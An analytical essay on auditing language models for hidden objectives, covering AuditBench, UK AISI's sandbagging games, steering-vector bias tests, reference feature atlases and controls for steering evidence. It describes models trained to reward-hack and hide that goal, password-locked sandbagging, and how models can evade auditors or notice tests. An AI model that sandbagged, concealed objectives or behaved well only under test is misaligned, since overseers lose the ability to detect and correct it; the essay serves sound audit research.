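### The hidden-objective audit

Researchers must know the right answer to score auditors, so they train a behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with a model that pursued reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the designers wanted. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*.

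Seth and Sankarapu cite this audit in favour of interpretability, reporting that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to data. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of access to features from that of access to data. The successful teams may have found the objective by examining features, by searching the data, or by using one to make sense of the other. Training data can reveal the objective almost outright if it includes text that describes it. To measure what features add, the experiment would have needed one team with features and no data, and another with data and no features.

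Four teams is also a very small sample. If one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The audit is good evidence that skilled people with broad access can find a concealed objective, but much weaker evidence that they need to read or steer activations to do so.

### AuditBench

Human auditors can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues, who include Anthropic staff and fellows, used an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They built 56 versions of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B for the agent to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

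Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method based on examples of evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalises confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In all 13 set-ups it can chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of them it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checks whether any of them is right. The agent investigates each target 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 896 investigations per set-up.

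Several of the tools change how the target produces text. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the target's reply and the target continues it. With user sampling, the target writes the next user message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the target continues a passage without a chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and collects the target's responses. The agent can also read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program.

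| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs activations | Successful investigations |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Petri transcripts | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools did better than honesty steering but worse than the scaffolded tools. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model. The strongest white-box tools were activation oracles and a second kind of steering, which pushed the target towards the state it enters when a prefill makes it start to confess. Each of these two tools beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

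The three best tools in AuditBench count as black-box, but most chat interfaces don't let users remove the chat format or have the model write the user's side of a conversation. A developer could allow both without revealing any activations, so the AuditBench results are partly an argument for better black-box access.

How much the white-box tools helped depended heavily on the target's training. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On models that learned from demonstrations, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confessing, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than without them. The black-box tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations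 and had the stronger training. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

SAE features did help on one model, which was among those with a hidden habit of criticising AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it noticed the bias. But it succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no activations.

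AuditBench tested only a limited use of features. The agent received a fixed report on 50 standard prompts, listing the most active features at each token after some filtering. The agent couldn't choose its own texts or use a feature to steer the model. Goodfire had also trained the dictionary on the original Llama model, so it may lack features that appeared when the researchers planted the behaviour. An auditor with an interactive tool and a dictionary trained on the target model might do better.

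### Why a good signal may not help the auditor

Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To judge a tool's evidence separately from the investigation, they had a grader that knew the planted behaviour decide which of the tool's outputs pointed to it. The grader's job is much easier than the agent's, because the agent has to think of the right hypothesis before it can recognise evidence for it.

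For instance, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. The SAE report on one of these models included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't test for that kind of cheating.

The agent also neglected some tools and relied too much on others. It left text completion unused in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with ordinary chat. Honesty steering often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these false leads.

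More access can make an audit worse if the auditor has no good way to use it. Text completion added nothing until a helper model wrote the prompts. It then raised the success rate by more than 20 points without any further access to the target. An auditor with a short deadline may similarly gain little from raw activations. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

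### UK AISI's sandbagging games

Human auditors had similar trouble when UK AISI tested whether they could detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which of them were hiding their abilities.

The red team created its sandbaggers by password-locking, which means training a model to perform badly unless its input contains a password. The red team can use the password to prove that the model still has the ability. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to imitate a much weaker Llama model, Cedar on many kinds of test and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. Oak's password was easy to miss because it was the indentation in the description of the available tools.

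The other three models were harmless decoys, which Marks and colleagues' audit hadn't included. Baobab overused double negatives, a habit the red team also gave Oak. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked weak for its size.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and apply probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to sixteen correct answers per test. The table shows the team's estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

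| Model | Truth | Estimate after phase one | Estimate after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right about only one model, Oak. It suspected all three decoys and called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". After the second phase, it was right about two models, slightly fewer than coin tosses would get right on average.

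Sheshadri and colleagues cite the game as evidence that black-box access was insufficient. However, the blue team had the models' weights from the start and chose to rely mainly on black-box methods. Its deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger and would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the team didn't trust them enough to use them much. This was understandable, because the probes also reacted to the double negatives and were hard to calibrate. Like the AuditBench agent, the auditors had a useful signal but couldn't separate it from the noise.

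Training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored a sandbagger's full performance, which is how the blue team caught Cedar. Some harmless models also improved after training, so improvement alone doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The team missed Oak because they didn't have time to train it on the hacking challenges, although later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have exposed it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way to remove any sandbagging before measuring their abilities, even if they can't tell whether it was there.

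For sandbagging, permission to fine-tune looks more valuable than permission to steer, but the evidence on steering is thin. The researchers tried SAEs, and a method that adds noise to a model's activations, only after they knew which models were sandbagging. They found no strong evidence that either would have let the blue team win the game.

UK AISI had already found that probes worked less well on models trained to sandbag than on models prompted to do so. It also searched records of its past tests of many models and found no evidence of sandbagging, though it found some evaluation awareness and mild refusals. UK AISI still thinks white-box methods may be crucial for detecting sandbagging, especially if testers can no longer rely on models' written reasoning.

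### Steering as a test for bias

Seth and Sankarapu consider black-box tests good enough for measuring bias. But Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, found apparent bias in several open models that an ordinary black-box test had missed. In one experiment, they had models judge whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. The usual black-box test changes the applicant's stated gender and compares the answers. Cyberey and colleagues left the gender unknown and changed the model's internal representation of it instead:

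h′ = h − ρu + λv

Here u is a gender direction of length 1, and ρ measures how far the activation h is from a neutral point along u. Subtracting ρu removes any gender the model has inferred from the rest of the application. The vector v points the same way as u, but Cyberey and colleagues scaled it so that strengths λ from −1 to 1 cover the model's own range from masculine to feminine. They ran every application at 11 strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope measures the model's sensitivity to gender, and the model passes if the slope is close enough to zero.

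For Llama 3.1 8B, each unit of steering towards the feminine end lowered the predicted probability of bad credit by 5.1 percentage points. Changing the stated gender from male to female lowered it by only 0.7 points. To test whether the bias suggested by steering was real, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names. The gap between female and male names was 4.3 points when they used names that belonged only to women or only to men in US records. It fell to 1.3 points when they included all names that were at least 90% female or 90% male.

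These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one is a slope and the others are differences between groups. If the model's response is linear, stating a gender has the same effect as 0.7 / 5.1 ≈ 0.14 units of steering, and a strongly gendered name has the same effect as about 0.83 units. The tests may therefore have detected the same bias using weaker or stronger signals of gender. Names can also suggest age or ethnicity, so part of the 4.3 points may have nothing to do with gender.

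In tests on university admissions and medical questions, both steering and adding names revealed very little bias in most models. Steering barely changed how much weight the models gave to other facts about a loan applicant, such as credit history, while adding names changed it more.

The results on race are harder to interpret. Cyberey and colleagues asked four models to convict or acquit defendants based on a short quotation. Steering towards the models' representation of Black speakers raised the conviction rate in all four, but when the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four convicted Black defendants less often than white ones. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, steering raised the rate by 19.7 points per unit of steering, while stating the race made the rate 14.7 points lower for Black defendants than for white ones. A second steering vector, made from different texts,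 raised the rate by only 4.6 points.

Both results could be accurate. A model might treat Black defendants more leniently when a prompt names their race but more harshly when it infers their race from how they speak. An auditor who used only one method would be misled. Cen and Alur's point about attribution also applies, because the gap with stated race appears with an ordinary prompt, while the steering result shows what the model would do if a concept were stronger.

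In the credit experiment, steering suggested a bias, and a better black-box test then confirmed it. In a similar AuditBench case, SAE features led the agent to ask about AI policy. Finding hypotheses to test with prompts may be the most practical use of internal access for many audits. The final report can then cite the model's answer to an ordinary prompt, which anyone with access to the model can check. However, no single prompt can confirm that a property is absent.

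### Comparing a model with a reference panel

An auditor of a new model normally has to train and label a new feature dictionary. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose reusing one. They train a single dictionary, the atlas, on several open models at once, so that each feature has a direction in every model. To audit a new model, they run it and the reference models on the same text and fit a set of directions that reconstructs the new model's activations from the atlas features. Whatever the atlas can't reconstruct is the residual:

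r = h − Dz

Here h is the new model's activation, z lists the strengths of the atlas features in the reference models, and D holds the fitted directions for the new model. Wu and Che then train a small SAE on the residual. If the new model has learned something that the reference models haven't, it should appear there.

Wu and Che tested this on versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with planted objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand or arguing that the planets move in epicycles. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in the residual in all six runs. On Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary SAE ranked twelfth, and the best match from a dictionary trained on two models together ranked ninth. They didn't retrain these alternatives on Qwen. Steering against the top residual features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none.

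This is a weaker test of discovery than it sounds. Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing answers that showed the objective with answers that didn't, and the objective appeared in every answer of the first group before steering. Anyone who read a few of those answers would have noticed the dessert advertisements. The experiment shows that the method can find the internal source of a behaviour the auditor has already seen, which is useful, but not that it can find a behaviour nobody has seen.

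Wu and Che's audit of the ordinary Qwen model is closer to a real audit. The residual contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. Steering against them cut Qwen's refusal rate on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, while its answers to 100 unrelated prompts were essentially unaffected. But nobody planted these features, so nobody knows what a complete audit would have found. The result also depends on the four reference models, all of which had Western developers. The same features might have counted as normal if the reference models had included some with a background closer to Qwen's.

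The choice of reference models is a general weakness of the method. If every reference model flatters its users, flattery becomes part of the atlas and won't stand out in a new model. The atlas also fitted new models poorly, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, even though the reference models were about the same size. An atlas built from small open models would probably miss even more of a frontier model, and the residual would then contain too much for auditors to identify anything in particular.

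### From planted behaviours to frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and most tested behaviours that researchers had planted. Planted behaviours are in some ways easier to find than those a real audit would look for. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may recover their abilities more easily than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

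Other differences make planted behaviours harder to find than real ones. UK AISI's red team was trying to fool the blue team, which an honest developer wouldn't do. It also trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so they never had to reason about it in writing, while a model that planned its own sandbagging might reveal the plan in its chain of thought. It's therefore unclear whether success rates on planted behaviours overestimate or underestimate those on real ones.

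The ranking of tools is no more likely to carry over to frontier models than the success rates. In AuditBench, white-box tools beat ordinary chat by nearly 7 points with one method of training the models not to confess, but trailed it by 3.5 when the researchers changed only that method and kept the same base model, planted behaviours and investigator. A frontier model differs from these targets in many more ways, so nobody can use AuditBench to predict whether SAE features would help an auditor of GPT-6 Astra or a new Claude model.

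The failures are probably more informative than the successes. If an auditor with the weights can miss a planted behaviour in an open model, a clean result for a more capable closed model should provide little reassurance, whatever access the auditor had. The gap between what a tool detects and what an auditor concludes is also likely to persist, because both an AI agent and a team of specialists showed it. Better agents may reduce it, but larger models also have more features to search.

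A developer could test directly whether access to internals improves audits by planting behaviours in copies of its own frontier model and inviting several outside teams to look for them. One team could have only text, another the training data, a third activations and steering, and a fourth everything. Harmless decoys would show which teams were suspicious of every model. The trial would also measure the value of features separately from the value of training data, which the hidden-objective audit couldn't do. The trial would need many more than four teams, or AI agents that can repeat the investigation hundreds of times.

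## How reliable steering is as audit evidence

Suppose an auditor strengthens a feature labelled "deception" and the model starts to lie. The auditor has learned that pushing the activations along the feature's direction, at this layer and strength, makes the model lie on the prompts tested. The auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses this direction when it lies on its own, whether the label is right, or whether the model would ever lie without the push.

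If the model keeps telling the truth when steered, the auditor has learned less, because the direction may have nothing to do with lying. It may also be the right direction applied too weakly or at the wrong layer, or one of several that can each produce the same behaviour. Experiments from 2026 found most of these problems and suggest which controls an auditor needs.

### What AxBench measured, and what changed

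Much of the doubt about steering with SAE features goes back to a benchmark from January 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered the models towards a concept while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

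score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points on the three ratings scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method can't score well by forcing a concept into garbled text. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse than simple differences of averages, both at steering and at detecting concepts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels were part of the problem. They relabelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. If a feature was active on posts tagged "baseball" and inactive on others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the strength of each feature separately. On several forums, the features then steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. Prompting still did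 better. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) also reports good AxBench scores for a method built on sparse features. The method beat the alternatives on five of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning tasks, but on one of those five the margin was only 1.399 to 1.389.

SAE features can therefore steer a model, but prompting still controls it better. This advantage matters less for audits, which use steering to find out what a direction does. A bigger difficulty is that Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features whose labels fitted best, whereas an auditor starts with a worry, such as concealment, and has to use whichever feature comes closest.

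*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) summarises three other problems that Anthropic's 2024 study of steering and social bias had already found. The model's abilities declined outside a "sweet spot" of moderate steering strengths. Steering also affected behaviour it wasn't aimed at, and the texts that activated a feature were a poor guide to the effect of steering it. Later work has measured all three problems in other models and found that the decline in abilities is easy to miss.

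### Labels that don't describe the effect

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compare this to reading one cell of a grid. Their full grid varies the strength and what they steer: one feature, several features together, or a random direction. They tested it on three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers labelled one feature in Qwen3-1.7B "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the feature simply caused disclaimers, turning it up should have produced more of them or left the rate unchanged. The researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity, twelve times each, at five steering strengths.

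| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500 the model often said it was deep in contemplation instead of giving the disclaimer. An auditor who tried only −1,000 would have confirmed the label, while one who tried only +1,000 might have concluded that the feature prevents disclaimers.

Most of the contemplative answers were poor text. Only 12 of 96 passed a test for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Turning down a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example, because the answers were almost as varied as normal ones. This cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label predicts, but it also made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%.

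It isn't clear how common such features are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no further convincing case, but the screen had little chance of finding one because Qwen's text was breaking down at the steering strengths that changed its style. The safest practice in an audit is to report what the model wrote at each strength and treat the feature's label as a guess about the cause.

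### Damage that looks like an effect

Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent in ways that automatic graders count as a change in behaviour. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) switched off the features most aligned with refusal and measured how often models then complied with harmful requests. When they switched off 3,200 features in Gemma-2-9B, only 31% of the answers were coherent. A person checked 30 incoherent answers that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, and none contained meaningful harmful help.

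Filtering out incoherent answers doesn't always solve this. In Gemma-2-2B, with 1,600 features turned off, one classifier labeled answers unsafe but coherent in 47.7% of cases. A second classifier, which checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request, flagged 0.8%. An auditor using only the first classifier would have reported a serious weakness that probably wasn't there.

The usual filters are also weak, because they mainly detect very short answers or one word repeated many times. In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's settings, such a filter flagged no answers, although vocabulary variety had fallen to 35% of normal and every answer failed the stricter test.

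These failures are less surprising given the size of the changes. Qwen's activations had an average length of about 1,577 on the test prompts, and the strongest steering added a vector of length 1,000. The steered activations were about 1.6 times as long as the originals and at an angle of about 50 degrees to them (a cosine similarity of 0.64). Ordinary text probably never produces such activations. An auditor with read access can find a feature's normal range and treat steering beyond it as a stress test. Even within that range, steering can combine features that never occur together in ordinary use.

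A steered model can still write coherent text after losing other abilities. Luo and colleagues also tried to make Gemma-2-9B refuse more often by boosting its refusal features. At the strongest setting they compared, compliance with harmful requests fell from 90.8% to 0.4%, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 70% to 4%. A change of the same size along a refusal direction made from contrasting prompts reduced compliance to 14.2% and left the maths score at about 68%.

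A single ability test may miss such damage. Switching off 1,600 random features barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but cut its maths score to 38%. Random changes can therefore damage a model too, and their results need the same checks as those of the feature under test.

### Finding the right comparison

Sparse features appeal to auditors partly because they seem to isolate a mechanism. If switching off a few features removes refusal without disturbing the rest of the model much, refusal probably depends on them. At first, Luo and colleagues seemed to find such features in Gemma-2-9B. For the same total change to the activations, the share of answers that were both coherent and harmful was 6.6 to 10.4 percentage points higher when they switched off features than when they steered along the refusal direction at every layer.

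But steering at every layer spreads the change across the model, while the features concentrate it in one layer. When Luo and colleagues applied the refusal direction only at that layer, the features did worse than the refusal direction by 3.4, 5.8 and 28.6 points at the three sizes tested. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, the features had a large advantage over all-layer steering, but nobody has reported the fairer single-layer comparison for those models. The Gemma-2-9B result is a good reason not to infer a localised mechanism from the weaker all-layer comparison.

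Features also differ in how strongly they must be steered to change a model's behavior. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the lowest strength at which each feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 points on a set of 100 safety-related prompts. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 73 of 75 features reached that threshold within the range tested, but at layer 36, 46 of 100 did not. An auditor who stopped at the same maximum strength might have concluded that those 46 had no effect on refusals, yet refusals fell substantially when the researchers steered them strongly in the opposite direction.

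The strength needed to steer a feature depends partly on its neighbours in the dictionary. If two features' directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one also adds about 2 units along the other. In the same layer 20, features with closer neighbours tended to need less strength (rank correlation −0.546). The neighbours of easily steered features were also about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. Some of an easily steered feature's apparent effect may therefore come from its neighbours, and an auditor could attribute that effect to the wrong concept.

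An auditor who has the dictionary's directions can calculate these overlaps before steering anything. The calculation helps choose candidates, but it doesn't predict the exact strength. Khan and colleagues studied only refusal, measured only positive steering and didn't measure side effects. The relationship was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-8B it disappeared among features that responded at all.

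### When steering does nothing

A model can contain information that steering fails to bring out. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short medical cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's answers identified 65 of the 144 hazards that needed action. Probes trained on its activations ranked a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time (AUROC).

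The researchers then tried to correct the 79 missed hazards. They found 3,695 SAE features associated with hazards and clamped the top 20 to the average level those features had in cases the model got right. This corrected none of the 79 errors and spoiled none of the 65 correct answers, and doubling the level made no difference. Adding a direction built from the difference between correct and missed cases worked better. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 errors, leaving 76% uncorrected, and spoiled 4 correct answers.

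The gap between knowledge and action is probably smaller than these figures suggest. AUROC and the share of hazards detected are different measures, so the difference between them means little. The keyword search used to check the answers also missed some warnings, and a better search raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probes may also have had an easy task, because doctors had written half the cases, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished the doctors' cases from the patients' messages would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

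The zero result for SAE features is also hard to generalise. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases. It averaged 1,455 active features per token, compared with fewer than 300 in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, so it may not have separated concepts well. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but didn't test this. Random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak. Steering a feature with a known effect through the same system would have helped decide between these explanations.

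Several features may also be able to substitute for one another. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features that they could turn down one at a time without harming answers to everyday requests. Turning down all three together filled some recipes and instructions with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 after random changes of the same size and none of 360 after turning down other sets of three features. In Llama-3.1-8B, turning down one feature by a matching amount did about as much damage as turning down three, so the extra damage there may have come from the larger change. Still, an auditor who turns down one deception feature and sees no change in behavior shouldn't conclude that the model doesn't use that feature.

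### A model that notices the intervention

Steering experiments usually assume that a model responds to the concept being steered, not to the interference itself. In *Steering Awareness*, researchers trained models to detect directions added to their activations. This makes it worth checking whether an ordinary model notices steering during an audit, though it doesn't establish that one would.

A model that noticed the steering might take it as a sign of a test and behave well, hiding the behaviour the auditor was looking for. Or it might become suspicious, and the auditor would attribute the resulting change in behaviour to the wrong concept. This is a particular problem when testers suppress evaluation awareness, because the suppression could itself reveal the test.

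Steering along random directions is a limited check on whether a model behaves differently because it detects the steering. If the model detects random directions as often as the feature under test, detection alone probably doesn't explain a difference between their effects. But a model may detect an unusually strong concept more easily than a random disturbance. Auditors can also search the model's written reasoning for comments about interference and ask the steered model, in separate runs, whether anything seems unusual. A denial is weak evidence that the model detected nothing, since it may not report everything that affects it.

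### The controls a sound test needs

Each of these controls addresses a different mistake, so passing one doesn't make up for leaving out another.

| Control | What the auditor does | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Steers at the same layer and by the same amount along many random directions | Crediting a concept with an effect that any disturbance would have |
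| Unrelated features of equal size | Steers with features that are active on similar text but concern other subjects | Crediting one feature with an effect many features share |
| Several strengths | Steers in both directions, starting within the feature's normal range | Accepting a label that holds at one strength, or giving up on a feature too early |
| Prompting baseline | Asks for the behaviour in words, without steering | Claiming that only steering could reveal it |
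| Capability and coherence checks | Tests maths and knowledge, measures repetition and reads a sample of answers | Mistaking a broken model for a changed one |
| Held-out prompts | Chooses the feature and strength on one set of prompts and reports results on another | Reporting a lucky choice as a finding |
| A feature with a known effect | Steers it through the same system | Mistaking a faulty set-up for a negative result |

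Random directions are the most familiar control, but they're easy to beat because they overlap very little with anything the model uses, so unrelated features are a harder test.

Held-out prompts matter most when an auditor searches a large dictionary of features. If 1,000 features have no effect and each has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, about 50 will pass the first test. Testing those 50 on new prompts at the same threshold should leave two or three false leads. Wu and colleagues took a similar precaution in AxBench by choosing the steering strength on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half.

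A prompting baseline can show that a model is able to deceive users when asked to, but not whether it tends to. If steering does no more than the prompt, it adds little evidence about tendencies. Steering is more informative when it draws out a specific behaviour, such as loyalty to a particular company, that neutral prompts don't produce and that neither the feature's label nor the prompt describes.

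The controls take little computing. Testing ten features at five strengths on 100 prompts takes 5,000 answers. Twenty random directions at the same strengths, shared between the features, add 10,000. At 500 tokens per answer, the total is 7.5 million tokens, which is a small job for a frontier developer's servers. Reading enough of the answers to trust the graders probably takes more of an auditor's time.

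### What a clean audit is worth

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the method would have caught a real problem. Let p be the chance of a hidden behaviour before the audit, d the chance that the method detects it if it exists, and a the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the behaviour is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

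The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden behaviour, and a method raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 900.

| | Method detects 60% | Method detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour, audit raises an alarm | 60 | 90 |
| Hidden behaviour, audit is clean | 40 | 10 |
| No hidden behaviour, audit raises an alarm | 45 | 45 |
| No hidden behaviour, audit is clean | 855 | 855 |
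| Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Chance of a hidden behaviour after an alarm | 57% | 67% |

Even with the better method, there is about a 1 in 87 chance that a model that passes the audit still has the problem. That risk may be acceptable for a writing assistant that might have a mild political bias, but not for a system that could cause a disaster. With the 60% method, 45 of the 105 alarms are false, so an auditor would need to confirm each alarm before concluding that a model has the problem.

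Detection rates mostly come from experiments with planted behaviours. If a method that detects 60% of planted behaviours catches only 20% of those that arise naturally, a clean audit lowers the chance that the model has such a behaviour only slightly, from 10% to 8.6%.

Repeating an audit helps if its mistakes are independent between runs. A second clean result from the 60% method would then reduce the chance from 4.5% to about 1.9%. But if the method misses a behaviour for a fixed reason, such as a concept missing from the feature dictionary, it will miss the behaviour again, and the second result adds almost nothing.

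### When the developer supplies the features

An auditor might search a developer's dictionary for features about concealing goals and find none. The auditor can't tell from that search alone whether the model doesn't represent the concept, the dictionary failed to capture it, or the developer removed it.

Features can be missing without any bad intent. Jørgensen and Hansen note that a dictionary isn't guaranteed to be exhaustive and that its training probably favours common topics. A feature that appears often in the training text helps the SAE rebuild more activations than a rare one does. The concepts an auditor cares about most, such as a plan to deceive the model's developer, could well be rare. A developer might also withhold features for good reasons, such as to keep knowledge about weapons from leaking.

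In the illustration, suppose the auditor detects 90% of hidden behaviours whose features are in the dictionary and none of the others. If the dictionary covers two-thirds of hidden behaviours, the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%, and a clean audit leaves a 4.5% chance that the model has one, instead of 1.2%. If a developer left out the features that would expose a problem, the audit would raise an alarm no more often for a bad model than for a good one, and the chance would stay at 10% however carefully the auditor searched.

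An auditor can estimate the extent of accidental gaps by choosing a sample of rare concepts in advance and looking each one up. Finding 8 of 12 would suggest coverage of about two-thirds, although with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%. This won't detect deliberate omissions, because a developer who wanted to hide a deception feature would have no reason to remove features for unrelated concepts such as beekeeping.

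To test for a particular omission, an auditor needs a direction that doesn't come from the dictionary. The auditor can make one from contrasting prompts and check how well a few of the developer's features reproduce it. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison for refusal in Gemma-2-9B. The part of the direction that the 1,600 most relevant features could reproduce was 0.84 times as long as the whole. For 1,600 random vectors, the figure would be about 0.67, because the model's activations have only 3,584 dimensions. The full dictionary has over 16,000 features, enough to rebuild almost any direction, so the test is informative only with a small number of features.

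If the dictionary reproduces an independently obtained concealment direction much less accurately than directions for other rare concepts, the auditor has grounds to suspect that a feature is missing. The comparison can't show whether the omission is deliberate. But the auditor can steer with the independent direction instead, if the developer accepts directions from outside its dictionary.

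## Giving auditors steering access without giving away the model

When developers give outside auditors access, they worry most about losing the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Developers also want to keep their training methods secret and to stop anyone from using an audit version of the model to do harm.

Even an honest auditor can expose a model to theft or misuse. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists threats ranging from an evaluator who carelessly stores login details in an unsecured folder to government spies who break into the evaluator's systems and steal the weights. Steering is also dual use, as *SteerCheck* (2026) notes, so someone who can steer a model to study its safeguards can also weaken them.

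### RUSI's risk matrix

In their RUSI paper of May 2026, Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to eight security risks. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be much harder to carry out without it. A medium rating means that the access helps substantially, and a low rating means that it contributes indirectly. These are the ratings for three of the access types:

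| Risk | Ordinary queries | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of its capabilities | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Manipulation of the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
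| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to model internals is the riskiest type of access. Google supported the project and has an interest in how dangerous outside access appears, because it develops closed models. The paper doesn't necessarily represent Google's views, and Hurel and colleagues call their risk ratings indicative and open to revision.

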